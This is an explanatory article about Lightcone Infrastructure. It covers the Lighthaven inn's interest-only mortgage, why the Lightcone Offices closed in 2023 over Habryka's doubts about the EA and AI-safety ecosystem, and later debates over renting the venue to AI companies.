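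CinnasVerses, a critic writing on another forum, quotes a June 2026 LessWrong post that describes the mortgage as interest-only, so the yearly $1 million does not reduce the $20 million that Lightcone borrowed. The critic suggests that Lightcone's donors are in effect paying Tallinn, who would get a freshly renovated property if they stopped. Any secured loan works this way, but it is a fair description of where some of the donations go. Tallinn would probably not profit from a default, however. Habryka expects that Tallinn would lose money, because few buyers would want a hotel rebuilt for such an unusual purpose, and that preparing and selling it would take two or three of his staff between six months and a year.

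## Why the offices closed and how the plan for the inn changed

When Lightcone bought the inn in November 2022, it intended to move the Lightcone Offices there. The inn would have offered roughly what the WeWork did, plus bedrooms for visitors and room for events on AI alignment, rationality and EA. By the end of January 2023 Habryka had dropped this plan.

In October 2022, before FTX fell, he wrote a long list of reasons for feeling gloomy about AI and the people working on its risks. He worried that much of the work to grow the EA and alignment communities, including a lot of his own, was making the world worse. A few weeks later he signed for a building meant for those same communities. The purchase had been under way since at least July, so he may not have decided yet what to do about his doubts. But because he had them before FTX fell, it is hard to treat the closure as purely a reaction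 to FTX.

On 26 January 2023, Pace told the office's members that it would close on 24 March with a goodbye party. His message, which *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reproduces, said that Lightcone would make a "clean break" instead of moving the office. Pace thought eight weeks' notice was enough to avoid disrupting any SERI MATS mentorships. He copied the announcement to LessWrong in February, and on 14 March he and Habryka published their reasons. Pace didn't think cost had much to do with the decision, since he expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying.

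### Habryka's argument

An office helps the people inside it do more of whatever they are already doing. Habryka had assumed that the ecosystem was "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems", so that strengthening it was one of the best things he could do, but he no longer trusted that assumption. He thought the ecosystem was likely enough to be harmful that he couldn't justify the money and effort. He wasn't certain of this, and he thought he would probably come back to building the ecosystem in many possible futures, maybe most.

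Pace agreed with the decision for a somewhat different reason. He still thought the people in the office were worth supporting, but he mainly wanted to spend his time on something better. He pointed out that Habryka's worry was a much stronger reason to stop, because running an office more efficiently doesn't help if the office is making things worse.

Habryka thought FTX was unusual in scale but not in the habits behind it. He saw the same weak commitment to honesty elsewhere in the ecosystem, along with a readiness to push through plans because their expected results looked good. He had formed this view partly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he recalls colleagues responding to deception with surprising apathy. When an interviewer objected in early 2023 that FTX was a cryptocurrency trading business and not really an EA organisation, Habryka answered that it also ran the Future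 Fund, whose staff spent about half their time in FTX's offices in the Bahamas. That shows close ties between FTX and EA, but one fraud is not enough evidence that the habits were common.

Habryka believed that people worried about AI had helped speed it up. In his view, they had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, then the leading AI companies. He also guessed that alignment researchers had helped make AI profitable through their work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Profitable products attract investment, and he feared a race between Microsoft and Google.

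One commenter understood Habryka to think that all this had brought advanced AI forward by more than a decade. Habryka gave that only about a 3% chance, because computing would have become cheap enough within ten years for someone else to try the same things. Another commenter guessed around five years. These are rough guesses, but even a year or two would matter to Habryka, who thinks humanity's chances improve with more time. His argument is weaker when it moves from the field to the office, because his evidence was about what safety-minded people had done over many years, and he didn't trace any speed-up to the hundred or so people working in downtown Berkeley.

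Habryka suspected that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field seem respectable. A commenter named Thomas disagreed and put the figure at 10 to 20%. Habryka replied that he would count basically all of DeepMind's safety work. Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment there, said that a good part of his own work aimed to persuade others that the problem was real, and that this was worthwhile. But he thought it was wild to describe all of DeepMind's work that way, and listed projects on supervising AI systems and understanding their inner workings.

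Habryka said he was talking about people's motives, not how they divided their time, and that his impression came from conversations with Shah himself. Much of the dispute is about definitions. Convincing sceptical colleagues that AI is dangerous is very different from passing off ordinary AI research as safety work, and only passing off research this way clearly supports closing an office. Another commenter suspected that Thomas and Habryka were also counting different people, with Habryka including Anthropic staff who build more capable models, but nobody had done a survey that could settle the dispute.

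**Status and exclusion.** By Habryka's account, competition to be in the inner circle had become much worse since the Lightcone Offices and Constellation, another shared workspace in Berkeley, had opened. He worried about being left out himself, even though he ran one of the two offices. This was also why he so regretted having turned away interesting but awkward people. Several researchers had told him they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work showed this. He blamed a hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules, in which people felt they had to hold certain views to advance. Influential people had also privately asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors, without first leaving a comment arguing against the post. They did this, for example, over the claim that OpenAI didn't take alignment seriously.

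Pace also complained about careerism. He thought more and more newcomers were looking for an interesting, well-paid job. One of his interviewees often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to learn how to get rewarded.

Habryka warned in the same October list that he might be fooling himself. He wrote that people who feel alienated as their surroundings become more professional often invent "fancy rationalizations" for preferring the old ways, and he suspected that this was driving some of his own gloom. He also felt threatened by the growing expectation that anyone working on alignment should be an expert in machine learning. The warning seems most relevant to his complaints about status, which rested largely on his own discomfort and what his friends told him. It matters less for his account of the AI companies' origins, which others can check.

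### Could Lightcone have kept a better office?

One reader thought the argument didn't justify the closure, because Lightcone could choose whom it admitted, so mistakes elsewhere in EA shouldn't make its office useless. Pace replied that the office existed to support the EA community, and that Lightcone had no right to decide alone who belonged to it. He had excluded some parts of the movement that he thought were behaving badly, but had otherwise mostly admitted people based on their standing in EA.

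This explains why he couldn't fix the office while it kept that purpose, but not why Lightcone couldn't change the purpose, keep the 10 or 20 people it most believed in and ask the rest to leave. Asking people to leave after they had settled in would have been unpleasant, and closing the office to everyone meant Lightcone didn't have to rank them. Lightcone still ended up with a small, chosen group at the inn.

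Another reader said that the organisations in the office had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders that supported Lightcone, and would carry on much as before. If so, the closure did little to slow whatever harm Habryka feared, but it stopped Lightcone from contributing to that harm and freed four staff to think about something else. The quick replacement also suggests that the closure disrupted the tenants fairly little, which makes it easier to defend if Habryka was wrong about the ecosystem.

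### A new purpose for the inn

Habryka's doubts applied to the inn too, but he could reopen an office in about three months if he changed his mind, whereas selling the inn would be very hard to undo. He estimated that a sale would cost about $2 million in fees and losses, take roughly a year of one employee's time, and require more building work to turn it back into an ordinary hotel. Keeping the inn made sense on those figures, but this means Lightcone kept it partly because it had already bought it, and then had to find a use for it.

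In early 2023 he said he didn't know what that use would be. Two of the buildings were ready to serve as a retreat centre, so he planned to host a different group almost every weekend and watch how each behaved. He would then choose a few people whose habits he liked and invite them to work there permanently, adding perhaps one a month. At the Lightcone Offices the team had invited 200 people in the first week to get a crowd quickly, and he didn't want to do that again.

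By June he could explain more clearly that he wanted LessWrong and the inn to have a culture deliberately separate from the wider ecosystem, which he thought was too easily swayed by what looked respectable and exploited by bad actors. He believed owning the building would help because Lightcone could set its own terms there. He hadn't given up on the field. He still thought new alignment researchers learned best in person from people who had made real contributions, and he hoped they could do that at the inn.

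On 30 September 2023, Habryka announced that Lighthaven was open for bookings, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. Lightcone quoted roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, and $25 to $75 per person for parties. Groups whose work Lightcone thought was good for the world could get large discounts or stay free. Customers whose other options were much more expensive might be charged more than the listed price.

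A staff member said that Lightcone was happy to trade with anyone, whatever their worldview, and that agreement mattered mostly in deciding whom to subsidise. The announcement included praise from the head of people operations at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Within eight months of the clean break, Lightcone was again providing space to one of EA's central organisations, though that organisation was now a client.

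### Is Lighthaven a grander version of the offices?

In early 2025 a reader asked why Lightcone had made Lighthaven a priority after deciding that its office might be harmful. Lighthaven looked to the reader like a more polished version of the office, and they asked whether the team had decided that the ecosystem was fine after all.

Habryka replied that charging had made relations with users "a lot less weird and sycophantic". Lighthaven mostly hosted programmes, and he felt good about everyone in its small group of permanent residents, but he would have been at least very conflicted about giving the same support to everyone from the old office. He also considered Lighthaven more selective and less insular, because its big events brought in people from neighbouring communities. Pace added that the team had come to regret the ecosystem it first invested in but had never concluded that physical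 spaces were unimportant, and that Lighthaven was now close to the continuous festival he had imagined in 2023.

| | Lightcone Offices | Lighthaven |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Rented WeWork floor | Former hotel owned by Lightcone |
| Price | Free | Mostly paid, with some subsidies |
| Main use | Desks for daily work | Conferences, retreats and longer programmes |
| People with lasting access | 100 or more | 10–20, including Lightcone's team |

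The recent calendar supports most of this. Lightcone Infrastructure counts more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, with many thousands of attendees. Outside organisations ran almost all of them in 2025. Lightcone itself ran LessOnline, a festival that drew over 600 bloggers and readers, and Inkhaven, where 41 writers paid to spend November publishing a post every day.

In 2026 LessOnline ran from 5 to 7 June. *LessOnline ticket sales are live* (2026) advertised tickets at $550, rising to $675 in April. The following weekend Lighthaven hosted Manifest, a forecasting festival run by separate organisers. *Come to Manifest 2026! (June 12-14)* (2026) describes the days in between as a summer camp, with shared work, games and late-night talks around a campfire.

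The change is smaller for some of the old office's users. SERI MATS, now called MATS, runs its months-long programme at Lighthaven, so its scholars still do their daily work in a Lightcone building. Lighthaven also still draws people to Berkeley, as the office did. It has several resident scholars, and some writers have stayed there as a first step towards moving to the Bay Area.

Opinions differ on whether Lighthaven is less insular than the offices were. *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026) describes an evening event there as full of people enjoying "the world they have created for themselves". Thornton was hardly a neutral guest, since she went with a friend for what they jokingly call anthropology, their code for doing something disturbing. Still, she could join at short notice after her other plans fell through, which would have been less likely at an office with keycards and reference checks.

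### Selling space to AI companies

Lighthaven rents to almost anyone, including customers that some donors dislike. In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025), who somewhat regretted his own donation to Lightcone, objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a speaker. He also reported that Habryka would let AI companies recruit there for work on more capable systems, perhaps at a higher price. Samin argued that people had donated to a place that promised to improve humanity's long-term future, and would not have funded a conference hotel open to companies they believed were endangering it. Much of the post concerns a separate quarrel over confidential information, and Habryka called many of its claims false.

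Habryka said Samin's account of renting to AI companies was technically true but left out how high the price might be. He suggested charging three or four times the usual cost of such an event, possibly more, which might pay for much of Lightcone's operations for many months. He argued that at a high enough price, the AI company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. He also thought it was good for people like Altman to attend conferences at Lighthaven, because he wanted it to be a place where people he considered harmful would talk to others.

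Samin knew of two donors who were unhappy, but another commented that Altman's visit was a good thing because cutting all contact with OpenAI would not help. Habryka expected nearly all donors to accept some price at which the money could do more good elsewhere.

Habryka's argument about price has a problem, as a commenter noticed, because a company that agrees to pay presumably expects to come out ahead. The price also looks too low to deter an AI company. At the top of Lighthaven's 2023 rates, a three-day event for 200 people would cost $150,000, and four times that is $600,000. Habryka has mentioned AI salaries above $5 million, so a company that hired even one person at that salary through the event might consider it cheap. The better defence is that Lightcone could do more good with the extra $450,000 than the event would do harm. That may be true, but Habryka had come to distrust this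 kind of reasoning about expected results in the ecosystem, and Lightcone would be judging a trade from which it profits.

Paid bookings address part of his worry from 2023. People who pay for a room have less reason to flatter Lightcone, and Lightcone no longer gives expensive support to everyone with the right reputation. Customers covered $3.2 million of Lighthaven's $3.6 million in costs in 2025. Lightcone told readers of Samin's post that it expected the venue to take only about 10% of its budget. But donations in 2025 also had to cover the interest payment postponed from 2024, which brought Lighthaven's share to $1.4 million of the $3.1 million Lightcone spent beyond its income.

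Charging does much less to address Habryka's fear of speeding up AI, because AI companies can outbid almost everyone else. Lightcone could address that fear more directly by refusing to host recruitment events for AI development, whatever the price, while still hosting debates with the companies' leaders. Habryka welcomed Altman on the grounds that opponents should talk, which is a reason to host debates but not recruiting fairs.
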